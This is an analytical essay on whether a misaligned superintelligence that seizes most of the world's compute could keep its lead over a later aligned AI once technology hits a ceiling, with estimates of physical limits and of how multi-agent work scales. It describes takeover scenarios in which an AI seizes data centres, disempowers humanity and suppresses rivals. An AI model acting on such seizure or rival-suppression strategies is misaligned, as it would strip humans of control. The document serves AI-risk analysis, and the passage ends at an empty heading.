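# Technology ceilings and intelligence ceilings in contests between superintelligences

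## The two ceilings and the contest in which they matter

A technology ceiling is the point beyond which more research yields no substantially better tool, material, machine or algorithm. An intelligence ceiling is the point beyond which neither more computing power nor a better design makes a mind reason, plan or predict better. A civilisation could reach one long before the other. For example, it might know how to build everything worth building and still find that a larger computer thinks better than a smaller one.

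The distinction between the technology ceiling and the intelligence ceiling matters most in a hypothetical contest between two artificial intelligences (AIs) that both far exceed human ability, where one arrived earlier and holds most of the world's computers. If there is a limit to the technology that can be discovered, the later AI can eventually learn everything the earlier one knows. Whether that makes them equals depends on the intelligence ceiling and on how much of an advantage greater intelligence gives when both sides have the same technology.

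### The incumbent and the latecomer

Suppose a company builds a superintelligent AI in a hurry and gets its goals wrong. The AI takes over most of the world's data centres, along with the chip factories and power stations that supply them. Later, a more careful group builds a second superintelligent AI, whose goals match what people want, and it tries to dislodge the first. The first AI is the incumbent and the second is the latecomer.

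An AI is aligned when its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake, correspond to human goals, and misaligned when they do not. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a misaligned AI with enough power may disempower humanity, leaving people without control over their own future.

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest (quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Both definitions compare a machine with people, so two AIs can meet either one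 and still differ greatly in ability.

Compute is computing power. Engineers measure a machine's speed in operations per second, and the work that went into a result in total operations (FLOP). The compute ratio is the incumbent's compute divided by the latecomer's. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a ratio of a hundred puts the incumbent two orders of magnitude ahead. Effective compute adjusts for better software, so an algorithm that is twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.

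Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. Chips improve by about 1.5 times a year per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient, giving a product of 11.25, which they round down to ten. On those figures, a rival one year behind has less effective compute by a factor of about 4.5 because its chips and algorithms are worse, and by a further factor of 2.5 because its owners have spent less on hardware. The first gap is one of knowledge and closes once both sides have the best chips and algorithms that can exist. Learning can't close the second, because it is a gap in the quantity of hardware, and it would be much larger if an incumbent had seized most of the world's hardware.

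The scenario already favours the latecomer by assuming that it exists. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) pictures the first superintelligences using their lead to prevent rivals from appearing, by political manoeuvring towards a merger or simply by selling better products until the competitors go out of business. The piece comments on the programmer Vitalik Buterin's reply to a forecast that Kokotajlo helped to write.

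### The hopeful argument and the reply

According to the hopeful argument, an early AI is so dangerous because it has inventions nobody else has. But there are only so many inventions to find. After the incumbent has found them all, the latecomer keeps going until it has found them too, and the incumbent no longer has any technology the latecomer lacks.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes such limits by capping the efficiency of both hardware and software, with growth in each slowing as it nears its cap. The model doesn't include rivals, but its caps imply that an AI with software at the cap would be only twice as efficient as a rival halfway there, and that the gap would narrow as the rival improved. Buterin's reply makes a related but more modest argument, which only requires the second-strongest AI to know enough for defense. He argues that if the world's strongest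 AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit buildings with sensors and air filters against a biological attack.

The reply to the hopeful argument is that technology is not the only advantage one side can have. Writers on AI takeover use the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead big enough to let one side take over the world, and Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines it by "technological and other advantages". Compute is one of those other advantages. If two AIs run identical algorithms on identical chips, but one has a hundred times as many chips, it can consider more plans, check each more carefully and run more simulations of what the other might do. If that makes it smarter, it may find a better use for the tools that both sides own.

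As a chain of premises, the reply looks like this:

1. Technology has a ceiling.
2. Both AIs reach it.
3. The incumbent keeps more compute than the latecomer.
4. More compute still means more intelligence, even when both AIs have the best possible designs.
5. More intelligence still wins contests, even when both sides have the same technology.

It follows that the incumbent goes on winning after the latecomer has learned everything there is to learn.

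The hopeful argument and the reply agree that technology has a ceiling and that both sides reach it. Denying either claim does little to help the case for the latecomer, because if discovery never ends, or the latecomer never reaches the end of it, the incumbent probably has better technology as well as more compute. Endless discovery would help the latecomer only by giving it a chance at a lucky invention. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) observes that new technology has often disrupted those in power, and that this would stop at technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having capabilities close to the maximum that physics allows. The ceiling therefore lets the latecomer catch up, but it also protects the incumbent from being overturned by a new invention.

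The later sections each test one link in the chain, except the assumption that the incumbent keeps more compute. This report doesn't argue for that assumption, and it could well be false. RAND, the American research institute, distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and warns that strategists often assume one or the other without saying so. If a latecomer could capture data centres, or build its own faster than the incumbent, the contest would differ from the one considered here.

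The claim that more compute still means more intelligence is also stronger than the one people usually defend. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. Even if that is true, it may not help the incumbent, because a ceiling could be far above the human level and still low enough for both AIs to reach. A LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, gives the reply more support. If intelligence does grow with the logarithm of compute, the gap between the two AIs depends only on the ratio of their compute. A tenfold advantage then produces the same gap however much compute the weaker AI has, because log(10*C*) − log(*C*) always equals log(10). The post adds that tasks have no maximum difficulty, so there would always be some that only the AI with ten times the compute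 had a fair chance of doing.

### One chess program on two machines

If a laptop and a large server run the same chess program and play a long match with equal time for each move, the server should win more games than it loses. The server has no chess knowledge that the laptop lacks, so the laptop can't catch up by being taught or by stealing secrets. The server's advantage is that it examines far more positions in the time allowed and detects some threats earlier.

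The laptop is at a disadvantage because its time per move is limited. If it had enough extra time on every move to examine as many positions as the server, the two would play about equally well. In a real contest, the slower side rarely gets that extra time, because the faster side keeps acting while the slower one thinks.

Genewein and colleagues also use chess engines as their example of more compute meaning more intelligence, but they write that brute force fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. They attribute progress to more efficient search, with good rules of thumb for which moves to ignore and quick estimates of who stands better. This argues against expecting a big server to make up for a poor program. It is a weaker objection to the reply, in which both sides have the best program there is and differ only in the machine. How much the bigger machine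 gains in that case has to be measured.

Chess also shows what an intelligence ceiling would look like. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved. A checkers program that always plays the best move cannot improve. Similarly, if the chess program already played perfectly on the laptop, the server's extra speed would not improve its play. A ceiling in one board game is much narrower than a ceiling on thought in general.

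### Four cases

Either ceiling could exist without the other, which gives four possible worlds.

| Technology ceiling? | Intelligence ceiling? | What happens to the incumbent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The latecomer catches up in tools and in quality of thought. The incumbent still has more machines and more copies of itself. |
| Yes | No | The lead in tools disappears. The lead in intelligence lasts as long as the lead in compute. |
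| No | Yes | The latecomer thinks as well as the incumbent, which can still put more copies to work on research and tends to find new tools first. |
| No | No | The incumbent leads in both, and each lead can feed the other. |

The reply describes the second row, but the hopeful argument depends on the first. Even in the first row, the sides are not equal. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of the same system makes no single instance smarter, but that a large organisation of them may be collectively much more capable. Whether a well-run organisation counts as one bigger mind or many equal ones is partly a matter of definition, and the incumbent benefits either way.

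A "yes" in the middle column has to mean that the intelligence ceiling is low enough for the latecomer to reach with the compute it has. If thought stopped improving only when a computer used the whole energy output of a star, and the latecomer had a few power stations, the contest would go the same way as if there were no ceiling.

### Earlier statements of the distinction

No single work seems to set out the whole argument, so the version above draws on several. The philosopher Toby Ord comes nearest to stating the distinction explicitly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asks where an AI that keeps improving itself would stop, and lists several possible limits. It might run short of training data, or exhaust what silicon chips or neural networks can do, and in those cases something better would remain to be invented. A higher limit is that of intelligence per unit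 of resource, where the algorithms and hardware are both optimal and only more resources could help. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself.

The incumbent's advantage would have to lie between those last two limits. Ord illustrates this gap with astronomy. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and if a galactic superintelligence would be smarter than a stellar one, an AI confined to the solar system could have perfect designs and still be far short of the limits of intelligence. Ord states this conditionally and does not argue that the galactic superintelligence would be smarter. He complains that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop improving only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then credit the result with omniscience or perfect rationality. The passage is not about two AIs in conflict, but elsewhere in the paper he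 warns that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Parts of the idea are older. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy argued that more complex systems need more components and therefore more matter, so the matter available for building computers limits how intelligent a system can become. On that view, size matters even if the design is perfect. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already separated speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where machines in a world consisting only of chess could keep getting faster but never play better than the optimal strategy. Neither work is about a contest. That half of the argument comes from disputes like the one over Buterin's reply, in which Kokotajlo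 feared that aligned AIs six months behind would lose, possibly to a strategy they had not thought of, while Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought they could survive such a delay.

### If the incumbent is aligned

None of the five premises concerns goals, so if they protect a misaligned incumbent from an aligned latecomer, they protect an aligned incumbent from a misaligned one equally well. The argument should therefore be reassuring when the incumbent is aligned. Kokotajlo draws a similar conclusion about strategy, writing that the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned but that it is "maybe OK if less-powerful ones are misaligned".

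The reassurance is limited because an aligned AI still takes instructions from somebody. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites the worry that people with a monopoly on aligned AI would hold far more power than any present technology gives. If the argument is sound, a later rival with less compute could not take that power from them either, whatever it had learned.

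## What it would mean to know every feasible technology

The first two premises of the reply, that technology has a ceiling and that both AIs reach it, resemble an older idea, Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, it will eventually provide every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. On this view, funding and luck affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually do, because research either finds another route to the same capability or makes the neglected technology so easy that a tiny effort completes it. Bostrom's 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* restates the conjecture to cover all generally useful technologies, assuming that civilisation does not collapse.

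Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of further work would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. The conjecture is also about what a whole civilisation obtains, so it doesn't guarantee that two rivals within one civilisation obtain the same technologies. An incumbent strong enough to shut down the latecomer's laboratories could be the only one to obtain them all.

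A civilisation that has completed the list is close to technological maturity. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* says that maturity requires capabilities that bring both economic productivity and control over nature close to their feasible maximum.

### Arguments for and against a ceiling

The simplest argument for a ceiling is that physics limits performance. No signal travels faster than light, and no solar panel collects more energy than falls on it. Inventions can approach such limits but can't pass them. Research may always turn up new problems when it solves old ones, as it has so far, but this wouldn't rule out a ceiling on performance. Engineers can keep finding uses for engines after engines stop improving. The record of new problems also comes from a period when most technologies were far from their physical limits. A stronger objection is that known physics may be incomplete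 and the real limits higher, though that would probably raise the ceiling without removing it.

Technology might also stop well below its physical limits. Bostrom (2009) considers three reasons it could level off permanently before it transforms the human condition. The first is that physical law forbids more advanced technologies, which he rejects because nothing in known physics seems to forbid them. The second is that they are too difficult to develop, but a long series of feasible steps would only delay them. The third is that humanity might choose to stop. That choice would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance needed to enforce it might itself transform the human condition.

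Difficulty is a better explanation if some technologies do not break down into feasible steps. Bostrom's example is an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could create by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. To stop a whole civilisation, such barriers would have to block every route to radical change at once, and he doubts that they would. But one barrier might be enough to stop the latecomer. If a decisive weapon were a system of this kind, the AI that could hold more of the design in mind at once might be able to build it while its rival never could. The two AIs would then have different ceilings, and the hopeful argument would fail for reasons unrelated to strategy.

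### Knowing a design and having built it

The history of nuclear weapons shows that knowledge can spread more easily than the means to use it. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States first used one. Spies helped, but Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two without them. He argues more generally that secrecy only delays the spread of a discovery, because scientists elsewhere make it independently. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce.

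A state can explain its bomb design to an ally and still have the design, but it loses any plutonium it gives away. Chips, factories and power stations are like the plutonium, so the incumbent can lose its monopoly on every design and still own most of the machines. Bostrom's definition of maturity covers both designs and machines, since economic productivity depends on what a society has built as well as on what it knows. A latecomer with every design but only one data centre would have reached the technology ceiling, but it would have little control over nature.

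Knowing the designs would at least let the latecomer start building. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that robots able to build more robots might double in number in about a year, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. Doubling helps the latecomer catch up only if the incumbent grows more slowly. If the incumbent starts with a hundred times as much hardware and both sides double every year, it still has a hundred times as much after ten years. If the incumbent stopped growing, the latecomer would catch up in a little under seven years. But an incumbent would probably stop only when it ran out of energy or materials, and by then there might be little left for the latecomer to build with.

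### How far away the limits are

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough estimates of how much further AI could progress. It divides future growth in effective compute into three parts and ignores regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Can both AIs have all of it? |
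|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 | Yes, by learning the algorithms |
| Better chip technology | About 6 | Yes, by learning the designs and building the chips |
| More chips, with the energy to run them | About 5 on Earth, 14 with all the Sun's output | No, they have to divide it |

The software figure starts from the human brain. Forethought estimates that a person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations, and it extrapolated that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take about 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching the brain would require an efficiency gain of five orders of magnitude. Software could go beyond the brain's efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains under biological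 constraints. Forethought adds four to ten orders of magnitude for better data and algorithms, which gives a range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The chip figure comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing information. A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell and keeps nothing from which anyone could work out the old value. The calculation takes five steps:

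1. Erasing one bit releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. One joule therefore pays for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
3. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
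4. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
5. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³ operations per joule. The limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Chips of the kind we use now would stop far short of this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors, could become about two hundred times more efficient. Much of the remaining energy goes into wiring. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while switching a logic gate takes between 0.1 and 100. Shrinking the transistors has hardly reduced the energy needed to charge each centimetre of wire.

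Ho and colleagues also point out that storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times more energy than Landauer's minimum, because heat would otherwise flip bits at random. If every chip that erases information needed this much energy per bit, Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would shrink to between 4.5 and 5.5.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle applies only to erasure, and a computer can in theory avoid erasing anything. It copies its answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to the starting state. Engineers call this reversible computing.

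Saving this energy takes extra time and memory. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) analyses a long calculation on a machine that can save only a few intermediate states. Each extra saved state doubles the length of the calculation that the machine can finish without erasing, but nearly triples the number of steps. For a long calculation, the method that uses the least energy is usually to follow each block of reversible steps with one erasure. In one example, the machine has room for four saved states, and an erasure uses as much energy as eight reversible steps. Advancing the calculation by four stages this way takes nine reversible steps and one erasure, which together use as much energy as 17 reversible steps. Erasing every old state immediately would use as much energy as 36.

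Even the reversible steps release some heat unless the machine runs infinitely slowly. Current hardware is also far from the theoretical minimum. Loss (2026) notes in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* that chips designed to recover their switching energy still move thousands of times *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* at each logic node. Loss proposes using the spins of single electrons instead, and calculates that such a device could use less than *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 per gate operation.

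A better reversible chip would raise the technology ceiling for both AIs, but it would also make the number of chips more important. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for energy-recovering circuits, reports that the energy these circuits use per operation is roughly proportional to their speed, so running a chip at half speed roughly halves the energy per operation. Under that rule, *N* chips running at speed *f* perform operations at a rate proportional to *Nf* and use power proportional to *Nf*². With a fixed power supply *P*, the total rate is proportional to √(*PN*). An incumbent with the same power as a latecomer but a hundred times as many chips would run each chip at a tenth of the latecomer's speed and do ten times as much computing. With a hundred times as much of both, it would do a hundred times as much computing, as with ordinary chips. Reversible computing therefore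 would not let the latecomer overcome the incumbent's larger stock of hardware.

### What the two AIs can share

The last row of the table depends on energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would multiply this by another billion.

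Together the three parts come to 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, 18 of which come from knowledge. An incumbent that had finished all the research would have 10¹⁸ times the effective compute of a rival using the same amount of energy with 2025 technology. That lead would disappear if the rival learned everything. If the rival did so but controlled only one per cent of the energy available on Earth, it would end up 21 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level, while the incumbent would be at 23. The hopeful argument is right that most of the incumbent's possible lead is technological and therefore temporary.

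The remaining factor of a hundred is the compute ratio, which could be much larger. If the incumbent captured all the Sun's output and the latecomer had all the energy available on Earth, the ratio would be a billion.

These numbers are very uncertain. Forethought calls its estimate a "rough research note" and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The software figure is the weakest. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also estimates how far software could improve beyond the brain. In a comment on it, the author explains that the estimate came from interviewing people about possible gains and asking them to guess the sizes. The author calls the results "especially speculative" and accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the published range. Mistakes in the software and chip figures would raise or lower both AIs by the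 same amount, so they matter less to the final comparison than to the race before it.

### How little anyone knows about particular technologies

An estimate of effective compute doesn't show how long it would take to invent a particular weapon or machine. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that almost nobody has tried to work this out. It responds to predictions that superhuman AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft travelling near the speed of light within a year or two. These predictions rely on the claims that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, and that enough excellent AI researchers could then develop almost anything in a short time. Epoch AI finds the first claim plausible, but the second depends on how hard each technology is to develop.

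It proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimate how long those AIs would need. It identifies only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in weeks. That is much faster than the yearly doubling estimated for robots, though the two figures describe different machines.

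People have sometimes worked out what is possible long before anyone could build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples of such work, and that a full list of attempts might look much worse. And while a sound calculation can show that a machine is possible, and so that the ceiling is at least that high, it can't show that nothing better remains to be found.

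How long the latecomer has to survive with worse tools depends on how hard the last important inventions are. If two AIs could finish the list in a few years, a latecomer might hide or defend itself for that long. If the last items took centuries, the incumbent could use its better technology throughout that time, and the contest might be over before the ceiling had any effect.

### Two meanings of "all technology"

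Knowing all technology could mean being able to do every kind of thing nearly as well as physics allows, or it could mean knowing every useful design. Bostrom's conjecture concerns the first meaning, since it covers important basic capabilities. *Technological completion conjecture*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives a looser version that covers all the technological capabilities physics allows. This makes the two meanings easier to confuse.

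No AI could know every useful design, because there are too many candidates to check. A protein, for example, is a chain of amino acids, and living things mostly use twenty kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids, which is short for a protein, can therefore take 20¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹³⁰. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A computer that had run on that much power since the Big Bang, at Forethought's limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, would have performed about 5 × 10⁶³ operations. If it had checked one protein with each operation, it would have covered less than one part in 10⁶⁶ of the possible chains.

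The technology ceiling can exist even if most possible designs remain unknown. A good method may find a protein close to the best for a given job after trying very few, in which case the untried proteins hardly matter for that job. Both AIs could likewise make excellent medicines, strong materials and efficient chips that further searching would barely improve.

The unknown designs matter more when a design's value depends on what the opponent has done. Suppose the latecomer writes a new program to guard its data centres. The incumbent would gain a great deal from finding a flaw in it, but general mastery of software doesn't reveal the flaws in every new program. The incumbent would have to search for them, and more compute would let it search more thoroughly. The search would fail if mature software engineering let the latecomer prove that its program had no flaws, so the advantage from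 compute depends on how much of the contest takes place where such proofs are impossible.

Plans raise the same difficulty. Bostrom uses "technology" for any useful information that people can pass on, including sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings, so a military strategy would count too. If all technology included every good strategy, two AIs that knew all of it would be equals in strategy by definition. But there are far more possible plans than possible proteins, and a plan's value usually depends on the opponent's plan. Two AIs can therefore share a complete set of tools and still have to work out how to use them during the contest.

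## What extra compute buys when both sides have the same designs

Suppose both AIs have finished the research and run the same software on the same kind of chip, but the incumbent has ten times as many chips. Its advantage depends on how it uses the extra chips.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, describes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however many of them try. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that a quality superintelligence must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The incumbent could use its surplus compute for any of the three, by running the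 same mind faster, running more copies of it, or running a mind that is larger or thinks for longer.

### Training a model and running it

Training compute is the total computation used to make a model. During training, a computer goes through examples and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference economics of language models* that the total cost of running these models now rivals, and sometimes exceeds, the cost of training them.

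A latecomer can make up a shortage of training compute by training for longer. With a tenth of the chips, it can complete in ten years the training run that the incumbent completes in one. It could also steal the result, since a trained model is a file. A shortage of inference compute is harder to make up, because it limits how much thinking a side can do at any one time. A latecomer with a perfect copy of the incumbent's model still has only a tenth of the hardware to run it on. It can make plans in advance, but it can't otherwise save computing time for later.

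### Thinking faster

A tenfold speed-up is modest by the standards of this literature. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Hutter argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up a mind does not by itself make it smarter. If an agent and its surroundings both speed up by the same factor, the agent makes the same decisions in the same order, and the speedup has no net effect unless it is measured against an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events and should decide better. But it also receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what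 anyone can work out from limited information.

In a contest, an incumbent that thought ten times faster than the latecomer would have ten days of thought for each of the latecomer's, but it couldn't think of anything the latecomer wouldn't reach with enough time. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this kind of mind weakly superhuman. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

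Speed is still valuable because some thinking has to happen in order. Yudkowsky calls this serial causal depth in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity, and having more inventors would not have changed that.

A fast thinker may also have to wait for observations or physical processes. Yudkowsky's examples are high-energy physics and astronomy, where researchers already schedule every minute on their instruments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time, whereas mathematicians rarely have to wait for anything external. Yudkowsky thinks most fields are not limited by their instruments, because most laboratories close at night, and he expects a rational agency that was waiting for its sensors to invest in better ones. Two AIs at the technology ceiling could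 not invent better sensors, though they could build more of them. They would still have to observe each other and wait for physical processes such as shipping, since a cargo ship takes the same time to cross an ocean whichever AI directs it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula that shows how such waiting can limit the value of thought. Suppose output depends equally on two inputs. One stays fixed at 1 and the other is *L*. Then output is

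*Y* = [½ + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, output can never exceed 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. At ρ = −0.2, increasing *L* a thousandfold multiplies output by about 10, increasing it ten-thousandfold multiplies output by about 15, and no increase can multiply it by more than 32. In Forethought's case *L* is the thinking that goes into AI research and the fixed input is the compute for experiments, but the formula would fit a mind waiting for observations equally well.

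Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries imply maximum gains of 2 to 100 times, whereas a ρ of zero would imply no maximum. Forethought thinks most of these maximums are too low for AI research, partly because the estimates come from firms that added workers, not from firms whose workers became smarter or thought faster.

The incumbent may not be able to buy much speed in any case. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and it needs each token before it can start on the next. Engineers speed this up by dividing the model among several chips, so that each chip has fewer parameters to read from memory. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times for every token, and this takes longer when more chips take part. In the simplest version of Erdil's calculation that includes this delay, the time per token on *N*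 chips is

*t* = *a*(√*N* − 1) + *b*/*N*

where *b* is the time one chip would need to read the whole model and *a* depends on the delay in passing messages. Adding chips reduces *b*/*N* but increases the other term, so there is a best number of chips even for somebody who doesn't care about cost. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, it is 26 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which produce at most 234 tokens a second. Putting 260 chips into the same formula gives only about 100 tokens a second. Engineers would not accept that slowdown, since they could connect a large group of chips in a way that shortens the delays or just leave most of them out. But they couldn't make the model ten times faster.

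Modern data centres contain many thousands of chips, so both AIs would probably have enough to run a mind of this kind at full speed. Giving the incumbent ten times as many would then barely speed up a single mind. Splitting each thought into more steps that run at the same time might make the extra chips useful again. Yudkowsky considers such improvements very plausible, but any such method would also have a best number of chips, and the latecomer might have that many.

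### Running more copies

More chips can run more copies, but ten copies are usually less useful than one mind at ten times the speed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can do the parts of a job one after another without explaining each part to a colleague. The guide's one possible exception is that a group may bring more varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also vary its approach.

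Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the limit on what copies can do for a fixed job. If a fraction *p* of the work can happen in parallel and the rest must happen in order, *s* copies finish it faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose 5 per cent of the work is serial. Even if an infinite number of copies did the other 95 per cent instantly, the serial part would take a twentieth of the original time, so the speed-up can never exceed 20. The incumbent's advantage therefore depends on how many copies both sides already have:

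| Latecomer's copies | Incumbent's copies | Latecomer's speed-up | Incumbent's speed-up | Incumbent finishes sooner by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 1.02 |

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. Teams gained the most speed when eighteen subtasks were independent and almost none when sixteen formed dependent sequences. Even on the most parallel jobs, the average speedup was well below the law's limit.

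Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which assumes people use more processors to do more work in the same time. An incumbent with ten times as many copies as its rival could watch ten times as many places or attack ten times as many computer systems. Its extra compute gives it a nearly proportional advantage if the contest consists of many separate jobs, but very little advantage if the contest depends on one long chain of reasoning.

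Copies of the same mind also tend to repeat each other's work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents running a model of 27 billion parameters twelve difficult tasks, including writing formal proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. Each agent worked alone for twelve hours, and a program picked out the best result. Fifty agents already achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the gain that a hundred achieved. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts is on average about

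μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

when *N* is large. This keeps rising but does so very slowly.

Agents did better when they shared notes. Wang and colleagues found that ten teams of ten beat a hundred separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average across all twelve. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. But one team of a hundred did worse than one team of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

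How well teams of agents do depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same total compute. Compared with single agents, teams ranged from 80.8 per cent better on financial analysis, which divides easily, to 70 per cent worse on planning in which each step depends on the last. They attribute part of the loss to a "coordination tax", because agents have to compress what they know into messages. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications.

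These are limits of present systems, and a superintelligence might coordinate its copies far better. Yudkowsky discusses a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against a crowd that chose its moves by vote, typically with about five thousand people voting. The crowd played much better than its strongest members would have alone, but it lost after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which weakens the example. He also points out that the players could only talk to one another. AI copies could share a skill or a half-finished analysis by copying it directly. This would reduce coordination overhead, but it would not let the copies work in parallel on steps that must be done in sequence.

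### Running a larger mind

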